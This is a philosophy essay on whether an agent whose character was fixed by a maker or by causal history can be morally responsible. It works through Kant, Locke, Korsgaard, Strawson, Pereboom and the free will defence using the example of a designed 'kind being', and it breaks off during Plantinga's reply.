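# Can an agent whose character was fixed by design or causal history be morally responsible?

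## What makes something a moral agent rather than a thing?

Someone is morally responsible for what they do when others can fairly praise or blame them for it. Adults normally are, and clocks and storms are not. Philosophers disagree about what makes an agent responsible, especially when the agent had no say in its own character because a maker chose that character or causes that began before the agent's birth produced it. Some hold that such an agent can still be responsible for what it does. Others think it is closer to a tool, which people use while it works and repair when it breaks. Much of the vocabulary comes from John Locke and Immanuel Kant, and most of the rest from the debate about free will.

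Suppose a maker wants to produce a being that will always be kind. She gives it the dispositions this requires, then leaves it to act without her. It understands language, weighs reasons and can explain why it acts as it does. Some years later, an elderly neighbour loses his wife, and the being gives up its evening to sit with him. Is the kindness its own act, or is it the maker's product? The neighbour could thank the being, which noticed his grief, saw that company would help, and came. He could instead thank the maker, as people who admire an accurate clock admire the clockmaker. Both responses seem natural, partly because the phrase "its own act" can mean several things.

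### Agents and patients

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong and that others can fairly praise or blame for it. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. An ordinary adult is both. An infant is only a patient. It does nothing wrong if it knocks over a lamp and starts a fire, but anyone who hurts it does wrong.

"Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives one influential answer to what the infant lacks. According to McDonald in *Existenz*, Frankfurt rejected P. F. Strawson's definition of a person as something with both consciousness and bodily characteristics because it also fits other animals. On Frankfurt's account, a person can want one desire rather than another to move her to act. He called a creature that has desires but no such preference among them a "wanton". According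 to Against Professional Philosophy's *A Theory of Human Dignity* (2021), his wantons include all infants, all non-human animals and some human adults. On his account, a wanton's will is neither free nor unfree, because the question arises only for persons.

Nobody can say exactly when a child stops being a wanton, and McDonald doubts that any exact necessary and sufficient conditions could define persons or moral agents. That may well be right, but the kind being is not a borderline case, because it has the capacities of an adult. It is puzzling because of where its values came from. Establishing that the being is a moral patient does not help either. If it can suffer, the neighbour would wrong it by exploiting its good nature and demanding its company every night, but he still would not know whom to thank for the first visit.

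### What "responsible" can mean

Someone who holds the being responsible for the visit may mean only that the visit shows what the being values. Philosophers call this kind of responsibility attributability. A visit made while sleepwalking would show nothing about the being's values, but this one came from a settled concern for other people. The being now cares about them, even though its maker gave it that concern.

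A stronger claim is that the being is answerable, meaning that others can fairly ask for its reasons for an act and judge it on them. The neighbour can ask why it came, and can object that he wanted to be alone and that it should have telephoned. If the being can recognise that the complaint gives it a reason to act differently, and would do so next time, there is a point in asking it for reasons. There would be no point in asking a thermostat. An act can also show what someone values without being done for a reason. A man who forgets his friend's birthday may reveal how little he cares, though he had no reason for forgetting.

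The claim that the being deserves praise is stronger still, and it too is ambiguous. Parents praise a four-year-old for sharing her toys largely so that she will do it again, and that kind of praise needs no deep justification. Basic desert means deserving praise or blame for the act alone, regardless of any good the praise or blame would do. Someone can accept that the being's visit shows its values, and that the neighbour may ask for its reasons, while denying that it has basic desert. Disputes about designed agents, whose values or dispositions another agent chose and produced, often stall because one side is defending answerability and the other is attacking basic desert.

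### Kant's two ways of telling persons from things

In *The Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), Kant distinguishes persons from things by whether acts can be imputed to them. To impute an act to someone is to judge that he is its author, or free cause, and to assess the act against a law. A person is a subject "capable of having his actions imputed to him", and everything else is a thing (Academy edition, 6:223). Kant adds that the agent must already have known the law that bound him, which excludes infants. He also describes a thing as anything that a free will acts on and that has no freedom itself.

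That last remark raises a problem for the kind being, because its maker's will certainly worked on it, so we have to ask whether it lacks freedom. It never acts unkindly, but for Kant this alone would not show that it is unfree, because he refuses to define freedom as the ability to choose for or against the moral law. He accepts from experience that people do choose against it, but he counts the possibility of straying as a lack of power. He contrasts free choice with "brute" choice, which only inclination can determine. Impulses affect human choice without determining it, and pure reason can move it to act. Whether the being is free therefore depends a good deal on how its maker made it kind. If she installed kindness as an irresistible impulse, the visit looks like brute choice. But if she made a being that sees why a grieving man should have company and goes for that reason, Kant's definition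 of free choice does not obviously exclude it.

Imputing an act to someone leaves open how much credit he gets. Kant speaks of merit when someone does more, in conformity with duty, than the law could compel him to do, and no court could have compelled the visit. But he also measures the degree of imputability by the size of the obstacles the agent had to overcome, and a being with no reluctance had few. One could therefore hold, on broadly Kantian grounds, that the visit was the being's own act but earned it little merit. Critics of designed goodness sometimes treat the lack of merit as if it showed that the act was not the being's own.

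Kant draws the other distinction, between persons and things, in *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He says that irrational beings are things because they have only a relative value, as means, while rational beings are persons because their nature marks them out as ends in themselves (4:428). He concludes that nobody may treat humanity, in himself or in anyone else, merely as a means. A man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it breaks this rule, because he uses the lender for a purpose the lender could not possibly agree to.

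In this passage, Kant describes things as beings whose existence depends on nature and not on human will. The kind being owes its existence to somebody's will, so the description does not strictly cover it. Still, Kant is distinguishing rational beings from irrational ones, and a few sentences earlier he claims the status of an end for "man and generally any rational being". He makes no exception there for rational beings that somebody made. Some philosophers nevertheless object that a creature built to be good could only ever be a thing.

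Ware (2019), in *The Concept of Persons in Kant and Fichte*, points out that Kant's "person" can mean a rational nature as such, a being capable of moral self-determination, or a self that remains conscious of its identity over time, depending on the context. This ambiguity helps explain why readers so easily treat the two distinctions as one.

Only imputation determines whom to blame, because it concerns what a being did, while being an end in itself protects a being from certain kinds of treatment by others. Kant expected the two to go together because he based both on reason. His table of possible legal relations lists human beings as having both rights and duties, irrational beings as having neither, and only God as having rights without duties. An infant also seems to belong in this last category, since it has a claim not to be used but there is nothing to impute to it.

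*Kant Incorporated* (Williams, 2025), by contrast, describes corporations as artificial persons, which have legal duties and can sue and be sued, but lack the innate right to freedom and equality that Kant gives to human beings. A court can hold a company liable without supposing that anyone must respect it as an end in itself. Whether a company is also a moral agent is a further question, since it acts only through people. If the neighbour learned that the kind being was an end in itself, he would know not to exploit it, but he would need a different argument to know that the visit was its own act.

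### Locke's "forensic" person

A century before Kant, Locke described a person as a thinking being with reason and reflection that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. In the same chapter, which he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he also called "person" a "Forensick Term", meaning a legal one, "appropriating Actions and their Merit". He wrote that the term applies only to intelligent agents "capable of a Law, and Happiness and Misery".

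According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity*, the two descriptions are connected because a being that can think of itself as lasting through time can plan with reward and punishment in mind. Locke also held that responsibility follows the person, not the human body. He argued that if Socrates awake and Socrates asleep did not share one consciousness, punishing the waking Socrates for the sleeping one's thoughts would be as wrong as punishing a man for what his twin did. By the same reasoning, if the kind being's consciousness no longer reached back to that evening, the neighbour would be thanking the wrong person the next morning.

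Locke did not require a person to be human. He repeats a traveller's tale about a parrot that conversed rationally, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Locke on Personal Identity* takes the passage to show that he was open to non-human persons, since someone might call the parrot a person but never a man. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal identity* attributes to him the wider view that morality concerns all rational beings, whatever their species. His two descriptions of a person don't mention how a person came to exist, but they do require the capacity to be happy or miserable. A being designed without feeling would therefore not be a Lockean person, however well it reasoned. Locke in effect makes this capacity, which is part of what makes something a moral patient, a requirement for being answerable to a law.

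### The positions on free will

Neither Locke's definition nor Kant's settles whether anyone has the freedom that praise and blame seem to require. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, the state of the world a thousand years ago, together with those laws, already guaranteed the visit.

Compatibilists hold that agents can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. They look at how an act came about, such as whether the agent understood what she was doing and would have responded to a good reason to do something else. Incompatibilists hold that determinism would rule out free will and responsibility. The usual argument is that nobody controls the remote past or the laws of nature, so nobody controls what follows from them.

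Incompatibilism leaves open whether people have free will. Libertarians (unrelated to the political doctrine) are incompatibilists who think people do have it, and conclude that the past does not fix all of people's choices. Sceptics about free will think that nobody has the kind that basic desert requires. Some sceptics rely on determinism. Others argue that chance would not make people free either, because a choice that happens by chance is no more up to the agent than one that had to happen.

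A compatibilist can sincerely thank the kind being, unless she thinks the maker's role undermines the being's responsibility. A libertarian will want to know whether the being could still have stayed at home that evening. A sceptic thinks neither the being nor the neighbour deserves praise or blame in the basic-desert sense, though she can still ask both for their reasons.

Kant is hard to place among these camps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, he feared that causal determinism would exclude the freedom that morality presupposes. He responded by separating the world as people experience it, where every event has a cause, from the world as it is in itself. Some commentators read him as a compatibilist for whom a free act is one that reason causes. Others stress his claim that anyone who deliberates must act under the idea of freedom, assuming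 that the choice is theirs to make.

### Determined, designed, controlled

An agent can be determined without anyone having intended the result. Genes, parents and luck could produce exactly the same kindly character without a maker. If determinism is true, the past fixes this agent's visit as firmly as it fixed the designed agent's, but there is no maker to share the credit.

Design involves another agent's intention, but it does not require determinism. A maker could give a creature a strong leaning towards kindness in a world where chance settles what it does on some evenings. In a deterministic world, a maker with enough knowledge could design the creature's actions as well as its character. She could arrange the starting conditions so that it made a particular visit decades later, without intervening again.

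Controlling a being differs from designing it and then releasing it, because a controller stays involved. Suppose the maker watches the being all evening and resets its desires from minute to minute. The neighbour in his armchair would notice no difference, but different things could have kept the being at home. If the maker is in control, a change in her wishes that evening would have been enough, and the neighbour's needs matter only so far as she cares about them. If she designed the being and then released it, her wishes that evening make no difference, and she may even be dead. Instead, some fact about the neighbour, such as his wanting to be alone, could have kept the being at home.

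We can fairly easily attribute the controlled visit to the maker. But the being she released responds to reasons through its own judgement, which is a large part of what people look for when they ask whether someone is answerable. So anyone who argues from a case of control to a verdict on designed agents, or on everybody if determinism is true, has to show that this difference does not matter.

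## Does having to act as if free make an agent answerable?

After its maker releases it, the kind being still has to decide whether to spend the evening with the neighbour. It may know that its maker gave it its kindness, and it may believe that the past fixed tonight's choice long ago, but it can't work out what to do from either belief. It has to weigh the neighbour's grief against its own plans and decide. Kant argues, in about a page of the *Groundwork* (4:447–448), that a good deal follows from this predicament, which every agent shares. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of the will and the highest good*, readers still disagree about what Kant's arguments here mean and whether they work.

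### Kant's argument

Just before this passage, Kant argues that a free will and a will under the moral law are the same thing. He says a free will is one that no outside cause determines. But a will is itself a kind of cause, and Kant believes that every cause follows some law. Since a free will cannot take its law from outside, it must be a law to itself, which is what he means by autonomy.

In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) explains how Kant gets from there to morality. Kant sets aside everything that would make a rule bind only some people. "You ought to exercise" binds a person only if she aims to be healthy. If God's command were the only reason to make honest promises, the rule would bind only those who must obey God. Once Kant has removed all such conditions, the law can require only that people act on principles fit to be laws for every rational being. He calls this requirement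 the categorical imperative and takes it to be the basic principle of morality.

He still needs to show that rational beings are free. The feeling of freedom could only tell him about human beings, and he wants a conclusion about anything that has reason and a will. So he argues, in effect, as follows:

1. A being that reasons about what to do cannot regard its own judgement as something that an outside influence steers. If it did, it would have to put the judgement down to an impulse and not to its reason.
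2. It must therefore regard itself as the author of the principles it reasons by. In other words, it must act under the idea of freedom.
3. Whatever laws bind a free being also bind a being that can act only under the idea of freedom.
4. The moral law binds every free being.
5. The moral law therefore binds every being that reasons about what to do.

Mieth and Rosenthal (2006), in *Freedom Must be Presupposed as a Property of the Will*, illustrate the first step with someone who judges a course of action to be best and then adds that she only says so because she missed breakfast. By adding this, she takes back her judgement. She may well suspect later that hunger affected her reasoning, but she will then withdraw the judgement or check it. They point out that the same is true of reasoning about what to believe.

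The argument depends mostly on its third step. Kant says that a being which can act only under the idea of freedom is "really free in a practical respect", meaning that the same laws hold for it as if philosophers had proved its freedom. He adds in a footnote that this spares him from having to give the proof. His claim is about which laws apply to the being, and it leaves open whether the being's choices are really independent of natural causes. It also leaves open whether the being will obey those laws. Kant thinks that people have inclinations as well as reason and often act against the moral law, which is why they experience that law as a command.

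It also doesn't follow that anyone may blame the being for breaking the moral law. Kant imputes an act only to its free cause, and a being can be bound by a law without being the free cause of breaking it.

### A device in the brain

Korsgaard defends the claim about deliberation with an example from her essay "Morality as Freedom". Suppose you know that scientists have implanted a device in your brain that programs everything you do today. It works by determining what you think, rather than by controlling your limbs directly. You decide to spend the morning working, then realise that the device must have produced that decision. You rebel and decide to go shopping, then realise that the device must have produced that decision too. You can't settle whether to work or shop by trying to outguess the device, and while you keep trying you will do neither. To do anything, you have to ignore the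 device and decide as if you were free.

Knowing about the device doesn't help you decide what to do, because at most it lets you predict what you will do. Suppose the kind being finds a prediction in its maker's old notebook that it will visit the neighbour on Thursday. The prediction may be correct, but it isn't a reason to visit, whereas the neighbour's loneliness is.

The example also suggests, however, that having to act as if free is not sufficient for being responsible. Suppose the device makes you decide to steal a coat while you are out shopping. You have to make that decision as if you were free, just as you did when choosing between work and the shops. Yet most of us would hesitate to blame you once we heard about the device, and would want to hold the scientists responsible. Because the scientists stay involved all day, we may learn little from this case about a being whose maker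 designed it and then left.

Korsgaard uses the example for a different purpose. Kant held that people cannot know, even by introspection, that their minds are active. They notice one thought and then another, much as they notice events outside them, so something other than their own reasoning might be putting their thoughts in a rational order. Korsgaard accepts that no theoretical argument rules this out. She replies that the doubt can have no real effect on what people do, because they have to act and nothing would count as acting while conceiving of oneself as passive.

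Korsgaard adds that doubting whether we are active reasoners is no worse for morality than for everyday planning. Kant thought that rules about means and ends get their force from desire, and that only moral rules needed a special defence. Korsgaard disagrees. Wanting to be healthy may make you want to exercise, but your reason to exercise comes from having made health your end. Someone who doubts that she is an active reasoner therefore has as much cause to doubt that she can take the means to her own ends as that she can act on a moral law, so she can't use the doubt to excuse herself from moral duties while she goes on making plans.

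### What "the idea of freedom" might mean

On Korsgaard's reading, the idea of freedom belongs to the practical standpoint, from which we look for reasons to decide what to do. When we explain and predict what people do, we take a theoretical standpoint and look for causes instead. Tenenbaum's *The Idea of Freedom and Moral Cognition in Groundwork III* quotes a passage from "Morality as Freedom" in which Korsgaard says that people need not believe they are free. They only have to choose as if they were, which they can do while believing that causes fully determine them.

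Hilary Bok defends a related position in *Freedom and Responsibility* (1998), though more as a view in Kant's spirit than as an interpretation of him. For Bok, the alternatives that matter to someone who is deciding are the acts she would perform if she chose them. Determinism doesn't remove these alternatives. Even if the past has already settled which you will choose, it can still be true that you would catch the train if you chose to, and that you would stay at home if you chose to.

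In "Two Standpoints and the Belief in Freedom" (2000), Dana Nelkin questions whether an appeal to standpoints can resolve the conflict between freedom and determinism. The same person takes up both standpoints, one when she predicts and the other when she decides. If she believes that her choices are free when she deliberates and that they are not free when she studies physics, and she means the same thing by "free" both times, she contradicts herself. If she means different things, there was no conflict, but someone still has to explain what "free" means to a person who is deciding. Bok's account of alternatives is one such explanation.

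On Reath's reading of Kant in *Autonomy and the Idea of Freedom* (2019), anyone who makes a judgement takes it to apply the standards for that kind of question correctly, without influence from anything irrelevant. Acting under the idea of freedom means being committed to those standards. A bookkeeper who adds up a column of figures assumes that arithmetic settles the total and that her mood does not. Her total may be wrong and still be a judgement, but she can't put down a figure as the answer while thinking that her mood determined it. Reath does hold that a thought directly caused by an impulse is not really a judgement. He is less sure that the idea of freedom requires several causally open futures at the moment of choice, and he finds no clear claim in Kant's passage that it does.

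This reading brings us closer to answerability, because other people can apply the same standards. If a colleague finds a slip in the column, the bookkeeper cannot defend the total by saying that the laws of nature produced it. That may be true, but she had claimed that the total was right. The kind being is in a similar position if it judges that the neighbour needs company and he tells it that he wanted to be alone. His complaint bears directly on a judgement the being had already committed itself to. But Reath's point about judgement doesn't by itself show that every reasoner must accept moral standards.

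Tenenbaum denies, partly on textual grounds, that Kant was trying to prove the moral law from the idea of freedom. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant warns that moral principles would lose all validity if the will were not free (A468/B496). In the *Groundwork*, he says that people would have to give up the thought of freedom if it contradicted nature (4:456). Kant seems to have had little reason to worry about this if morality required only that people choose as if they were free.

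Tenenbaum also thinks the device example proves too little. It shows only that whether determinism is true is irrelevant to whether you should spend the morning working. Whether an infinitely wise God created the universe is usually irrelevant to that too, but nobody would conclude that you must work as if he had, or as if he hadn't. Learning that you were free wouldn't help you choose between working and going to the shops either.

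He argues that even if you have to act as if something were true, you need not accept everything that would follow from it. Suppose you are playing tennis against Roger Federer. You have to try to win, and in that sense you must play as if you could. A spectator then offers you a bet that costs ten dollars if you lose the match and pays a million if you win. You can rationally turn it down, because you know you are going to lose. An agent who had to act as if she were free could perhaps turn down the obligations of a free being in the same way.

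A reply can be drawn from Korsgaard's 2024 paper. You can spend the morning working while believing that the universe is godless, but not while regarding yourself as passive, so the assumption that you are active is not just another irrelevant belief. On her account, the laws of practical reason describe what acting is. Someone who never takes the means to her ends fails to bring anything about, and if she doesn't choose her own principles, what happens is not fully her doing. So you could not reject these laws and still act. This is an ambitious claim, since plenty of people seem to act very effectively while ignoring morality. Korsgaard can say that they try to act and fall short of the standards that define action, but a critic may wonder why an effective thief should care about that.

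Tenenbaum himself suggests that Kant often uses "idea" for a standard of perfection. No one fully matches the idea of virtue, for example, but people measure themselves by it. Acting under the idea of freedom would then mean having the ideal of complete self-determination, in which reason alone moves one to act. The laws of freedom spell out this ideal, so they bind any being that has it. On this reading, the passage doesn't tell people how to find out whether they are such beings. Tenenbaum thinks they find out through their awareness of the moral law, as Kant says in the *Critique of Practical Reason*. He allows that there could be "Humean beings", whose reason only works out how to satisfy their desires. They would deliberate and choose, but the moral law would not bind them.

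The kind being might be one of these. Suppose its maker gave it a powerful desire for other people's comfort and a talent for planning. It would think carefully about how to comfort the neighbour, and it would treat his complaint as useful information about what he finds comforting. On Tenenbaum's reading, this deliberation wouldn't tell us whether the being is under the moral law. We would still have to ask whether seeing that it ought to do something could move it without that desire. Korsgaard thinks Kant was wrong to suppose that a being could be rational about means and ends alone. If she is right, any being that deliberates is under the moral law.

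### From deciding to answering for the decision

If Kant's argument works, the kind being must regard itself as free, but that leaves open whether the neighbour must regard it as free too. Kant says that "we" must lend the idea of freedom to every rational being with a will. Mieth and Rosenthal think this could mean either that onlookers must recognise that the being regards itself as free (the weak claim) or that they must regard it as free themselves (the strong claim). They think the strong claim would hold for a being with a perfectly rational will, but people cannot know whether they have one. When a being merely deliberates, an onlooker can consistently say that it has to see its judgements as the work of reason and that they are really the work of impulse, as the scientists who programmed the device could say about you.

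Kant based blame on more than what people must assume when they decide. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he mocks the view that an action is free as long as its causes lie inside the agent. A turnspit, a device for roasting meat, also moves by itself once someone has wound it up (5:96–97). As Kleingeld explains in *Me, My Will, and I*, we don't hold the turnspit responsible for turning, and Kant thinks we would have no better reason to hold a person responsible if all that moved him were an inner psychology set going by past causes.

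Kant's best-known example of blame is a man who tells a malicious lie. We can trace the lie to a bad upbringing, bad company and a temperament with little sense of shame, and may even believe that these causes determined it. We blame him anyway, because we think that reason could and should have led him to act differently. According to Kleingeld, Kant distinguishes explaining the lie, which means looking for its causes in nature, from imputing it to the agent, which means judging him, as he is in himself, by moral laws. Kant bases belief in the agent's freedom on awareness of moral obligation. If a ruler threatens to hang a man unless he testifies falsely against someone innocent, the man becomes aware that he could refuse. But he learns this about himself, and onlookers who blame him for giving in have to assume that he could have refused.

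Kleingeld thinks that readers have generally misunderstood what Kant means by freedom. She argues that he took the concept from the republican political tradition, which contrasts freedom with slavery and dependence rather than with determinism. If we apply that contrast here, the person with the device is unfree in a way that an ordinary determined person is not, because the scientists are her masters. A maker who designs a being and then leaves it alone is not so obviously its master.

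Korsgaard extends the practical standpoint to other people in "Creating the Kingdom of Ends" (1992), an essay on responsibility in personal relationships. She argues that holding someone responsible is primarily a practical stance, that of treating her as someone to reason with, make agreements with and rely on, rather than the discovery of a fact about her will. Suppose the neighbour and the kind being agree that it will come on Tuesdays. He then relies on it to keep its word, which is different from relying on the kettle to boil. He could hardly make the agreement while seeing the being's part in it only as an event to predict. So if I have to regard myself as free in order to decide, I have to regard anyone I decide something with as free too.

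This gives the neighbour a reason to treat the being as answerable, but it makes responsibility depend partly on the relationship. Korsgaard accepts that one person can reasonably hold someone responsible when another person reasonably does not. That seems right about small grievances between friends, but much less satisfactory about a murder. A stance also has to suit its object. The neighbour could not sensibly make agreements with a thermostat, because it could never answer him. The stance surely suits the kind being because the being can recognise reasons and keep its word, so its answerability depends a good deal on those capacities.

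Nelkin argues more directly in "The Sense of Freedom" (2004) that anyone who deliberates rationally has a sense that her acts are up to her in a way that makes her accountable for them, and that this sense doesn't commit her to thinking that determinism is false. If so, the being that decides to visit already regards itself as accountable, and it would be odd for it to tell the neighbour that its reasons were none of his business. This doesn't show that it is accountable, since an agent can be mistaken about that.

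### Resentment and gratitude

In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson points out that resentment and gratitude are reactions to the attitudes others show us. If someone accidentally treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Strawson calls the outlook from which we have such feelings the participant attitude. He contrasts it with the objective attitude, from which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train.

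Sometimes we drop our resentment because we learn that the man who stepped on our hand didn't see it, or that somebody pushed him. We still think of him as a person who could wrong us, but he showed no ill will this time. If we learn something about the man himself, such as that he is severely deranged or was acting under hypnosis, we move towards the objective attitude. Strawson argues that determinism would not give us a reason to respond to everyone in either way, since it does not imply that everyone always acts by accident or that everyone is deranged. He also doubts that human beings could give up the participant attitude entirely. If they could choose to, he thinks, they would have to weigh what human life would gain and lose, and the truth of determinism would not settle that.

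This is a compatibilist argument, and it doesn't rely on what an agent must assume about itself. The visit showed goodwill, so the neighbour has what he normally needs for gratitude. But hypnosis is an uncomfortable example for anyone who wants to say the same about designed agents, because one person puts intentions into another. Strawson also mentions people whose minds have been systematically perverted, and a critic could add design to the list. His defender could reply that these conditions interfere with a person's capacity for ordinary relationships, whereas the kind being got that capacity from its maker. I find this reply more convincing about a being that can understand a complaint and change its ways, but Strawson's examples alone don't settle the matter. Incompatibilists think the hypnotised man escapes blame because he did not control the sources of his act, and they add that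 if determinism is true, nobody controls the sources of their acts.

Some critics also object that the practice of holding people responsible could be natural, and even impossible to give up, without being fair. Strawson answers that we can criticise particular reactions from within the practice, such as resenting a messenger for bringing bad news, but that the practice as a whole neither has nor needs an external justification. His answer is easier to accept for feelings such as resentment than for punishments such as prison.

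### Is a necessary assumption enough to justify blame?

An assumption can be unavoidable and still be false. In a familiar optical illusion, two lines still look unequal after we have measured them and found them to be the same length. In his footnote, Kant deals with this problem for obligation by claiming that the moral law binds a being that must act under the idea of freedom, even if nobody can prove that it is free. Korsgaard adds that doubts about our activity can't affect what we do. Both replies help someone who is asking what she herself should do, but they are less help to a judge deciding whether to send a man to prison. She has to think of herself as free while she reaches her verdict, but she doesn't have to think of him as free, and she can decide to release him.

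Perhaps deliberation doesn't even require an assumption of freedom. Pereboom (2025), in *Kant on Free Will*, points out that people who are deliberating almost never know which choice their circumstances will cause. As far as they know, several options are open, so advice about what they ought to do can guide them even if determinism is true. Tenenbaum argues that a deliberator must also suppose her choice will be effective. Someone who knows she cannot win the New York marathon has no use for deliberating about whether to win it. But a deliberator can believe her choice will be effective without believing it is free in any sense that determinism threatens.

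A Kantian can accept all this and say that the idea of freedom was never about open futures. Reath's reading fits that answer, and so does Kant's refusal to define freedom as an ability to choose for or against the moral law. But the argument then proves less. If an agent considers its options, doesn't know what it will choose and acts on the result of its reasoning, other people can usefully offer it reasons and ask for its own. That is most of what answerability requires, but it gives no support to basic desert.

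Kant wanted more than this, partly because he held that "ought" implies "can". If natural causes always determine what people do, it seems that a person who acted wrongly could not have acted otherwise, so it was never true that she ought to have. Pereboom replies that other moral judgements could still be true even if judgements about what people ought to have done were not. If a man's genes and abusive childhood determine that he will commit violent crimes, the crimes are still wrong. We can also still tell someone tempted to embezzle that embezzlement is bad.

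Pereboom's main complaint concerns blame. By Kant's own account, nobody has evidence that people possess transcendental freedom, the power to act without prior causes determining how they use it. Kant claims only that the idea contains no contradiction, which is weak support. The idea that water is an element contains no contradiction either, but water could not be an element. Pereboom also notes that if the free self and the self that appears in nature are distinct, Kant's picture requires a strange coincidence. Every free choice would have to match what natural causes had already determined, though one would expect the two to diverge eventually. Kant has to support the belief in freedom with practical reasons, among them that judgements of blame would otherwise be false.

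Pereboom tests this on one of Kant's own examples. An island society is about to dissolve, and Kant insists that it must first execute its last murderer, although the punishment will do no good. Suppose the murderer protests that earlier causes determined him to kill. The islanders would have to reply that they have no evidence he was free and can't show that such freedom is even possible, but that believing in it is consistent and they need the belief to justify punishing people like him. Pereboom finds this reply dubious. He argues that harming someone because he supposedly deserves it requires a much stronger justification.

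Kant might appeal to his later claim that the authority of the moral law is a "fact of reason", from which people can infer that they are free. Pereboom thinks this justifies presupposing freedom for practical purposes but does not provide theoretical knowledge of it. If he is right, the murderer still has a fair complaint. A compatibilist is in a better position than Kant, because she denies that desert requires transcendental freedom and so does not need evidence for it. Pereboom explicitly assumes Kant's incompatibilism here, so he would need a separate argument to convince her. He also says that Kant's practical reasons carry significant weight and that the general position remains attractive.

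People who gave up basic desert could still oppose wrongdoing. Pereboom recommends moral protest, which he adapts from the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi's account of blame by leaving out resentment. A protester opposes what the wrongdoer did, asks him to explain it and tries to get him to see why he should not do it again. The aims are to reform him, protect others and repair the relationship. The protester tries to change the wrongdoer through his own recognition of reasons. This is a reply to followers of Strawson who may worry that protest without resentment is too close to training, since a dog is not trained that way.

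If the kind being ever bullied the neighbour into accepting company for his own good, he could protest in this way, asking it what it was thinking and expecting it to do better. He would need a further argument to justify making it suffer on the grounds that it deserved to, because having to decide as if it were free would not show that it deserved to suffer. Gratitude is easier to justify, because Pereboom's high standard applies to harming people, and thanking the being harms no one.

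## Can a maker ensure that free beings always do right?

The kind being's maker could easily have failed. She might have misjudged how it would react to an insult, or overlooked some mixture of tiredness and provocation that would make it cruel. We could then attribute its cruelty to her limited skill. When philosophers first asked whether a maker can ensure that free beings always do right, they were asking about God, because a maker with unlimited power and knowledge would have no such excuse. Jews, Christians and Muslims have traditionally believed that a wholly good God, who can do anything and knows everything, created everyone, yet people lie, steal and murder.

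Many believers reply that people do these things of their own free will. According to this reply, known as the free will defence, God could have filled the world with creatures that never go wrong, but they would have been automata, and a world of free people who sometimes do wrong is better. The defence normally assumes that not even God could have made people free and also guaranteed that they would always do right. If he could have done both, then an agent can do right freely even though its maker ensured that it would, and the kind being's visit could be an example.

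### The challenge of Flew and Mackie

Antony Flew, in "Divine Omnipotence and Human Freedom" (1955), and Mackie (1955), in *Evil and Omnipotence*, argued that God could have had both. Mackie's version goes roughly as follows:

1. A person can freely do right on one occasion.
2. If so, there is no contradiction in a person's freely doing right on every occasion.
3. An omnipotent maker can bring about anything that involves no contradiction.
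4. An omnipotent maker could therefore have made only people who always freely do right.
5. A wholly good maker who could have made only such people would have done so.
6. People sometimes do wrong, so no omnipotent and wholly good maker made them.

The second step works because doing right on Monday doesn't use up a person's chance of doing right on Tuesday. Choices differ in this way from lottery tickets, any one of which can win, though they can't all win. Even Mackie's best-known critic accepts this step.

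Mackie argues that if people must make some wrong choices to be free, then "freedom" has to mean randomness, and their choices do not come from their characters. It is hard to see what would be so valuable about the kind being staying at home one evening because of a random event in its head. Mackie suspects that defenders of free will switch between two meanings of "freedom". They mean something valuable when they say that freedom is worth the wrongdoing that comes with it, and randomness when they say that God did not decide what people would do.

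This argument isn't enough to refute libertarians, who deny that every undetermined choice is random. A woman torn between keeping a promise and going to a party has reasons for each, and libertarians say that she can act for a reason whichever she chooses. Mackie thinks their notion of free will is incoherent but admits that he can't discuss the matter adequately in his article.

Mackie also asks why God doesn't leave people alone while they choose well and step in when they begin to choose badly. If God could do this and doesn't, Mackie thinks, the value of freedom in a wrong choice must outweigh the choice's wrongness, which is not how believers usually talk about sin. Otherwise, God has made people he can't control. But Mackie points out that being out of a maker's control doesn't make something free. A mechanic can lose control of his machine, and nobody concludes that the machine has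 free will. The mechanic may even have determined everything it does by his choice of parts, without foreseeing the result.

### Where compatibilism comes in

In his third step, Mackie claims that an omnipotent maker can bring about anything possible, but he doesn't explain how the maker could bring about a free choice. Flew's account of freedom supplies a method. Flew argues that when we say someone could have helped doing something, we mean that he would have been able to act differently if he had chosen to, because the alternatives were within the powers of someone with his strength, intelligence and knowledge. We don't mean that nothing caused him to do it.

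A shopkeeper gives a small child the right change, though the child would never have noticed a missing coin. She could have kept the coin, since she knew how to cheat and nobody was watching. Her honesty is why she didn't, and perhaps it made it certain that she wouldn't. On Flew's account she still acted freely. He would still call the act free if God had arranged the laws of nature so that she would grow up honest and meet this child, because that takes away none of her abilities. God could have made similar arrangements for everybody, and Flew concludes that there is no contradiction in God's arranging the laws of nature so that all people always freely do right.

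John Hick, in *The Problem of Evil*, thinks this leaves out who did the arranging. He accepts that an act can be free even if it flows from the agent's own nature and is therefore predictable. But he compares people whom God had made to act in a certain way with a patient who carries out a hypnotist's suggestions after waking from the trance. The patient seems free, even to himself, but another person's will has already settled what he will want. Hick concludes that such people could not be free or responsible in God's sight, even if they seemed free to themselves.

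Hick's claim is about being free in relation to someone. He could accept that the child can sensibly thank the shopkeeper but deny that God can, just as a hypnotist could hardly feel flattered by a compliment he had planted in someone. On this view, the kind being's maker would be in the wrong position to praise the visit, but the neighbour might not be.

The comparison is weak, however, because hypnotic suggestion bypasses the patient's judgement. A patient told to open a window may do so even in a snowstorm. The shopkeeper is using her judgement, and if she learned that the child had stolen the money, she would probably do something different with the coin. Flew can therefore say that the patient is unfree because his judgement plays no part, not because someone else's will lies behind the act. To rule out this explanation, Hick would need a case in which the hypnotist gave his patient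 a complete and sensible character, and it isn't obvious whether that patient would be free.

### Plantinga's reply

Alvin Plantinga, in *The Free Will Defence* (1965), thinks that Flew's objection is merely verbal. He finds it paradoxical to say that someone acts freely if causes determine everything she does, but he offers to let Flew keep the word "free" and uses "unfettered" for actions that are both free in Flew's sense and causally undetermined. He then says that God made people some of whose actions are unfettered, and that a world where unfettered people do both good and evil is better than one where fettered people do only good.

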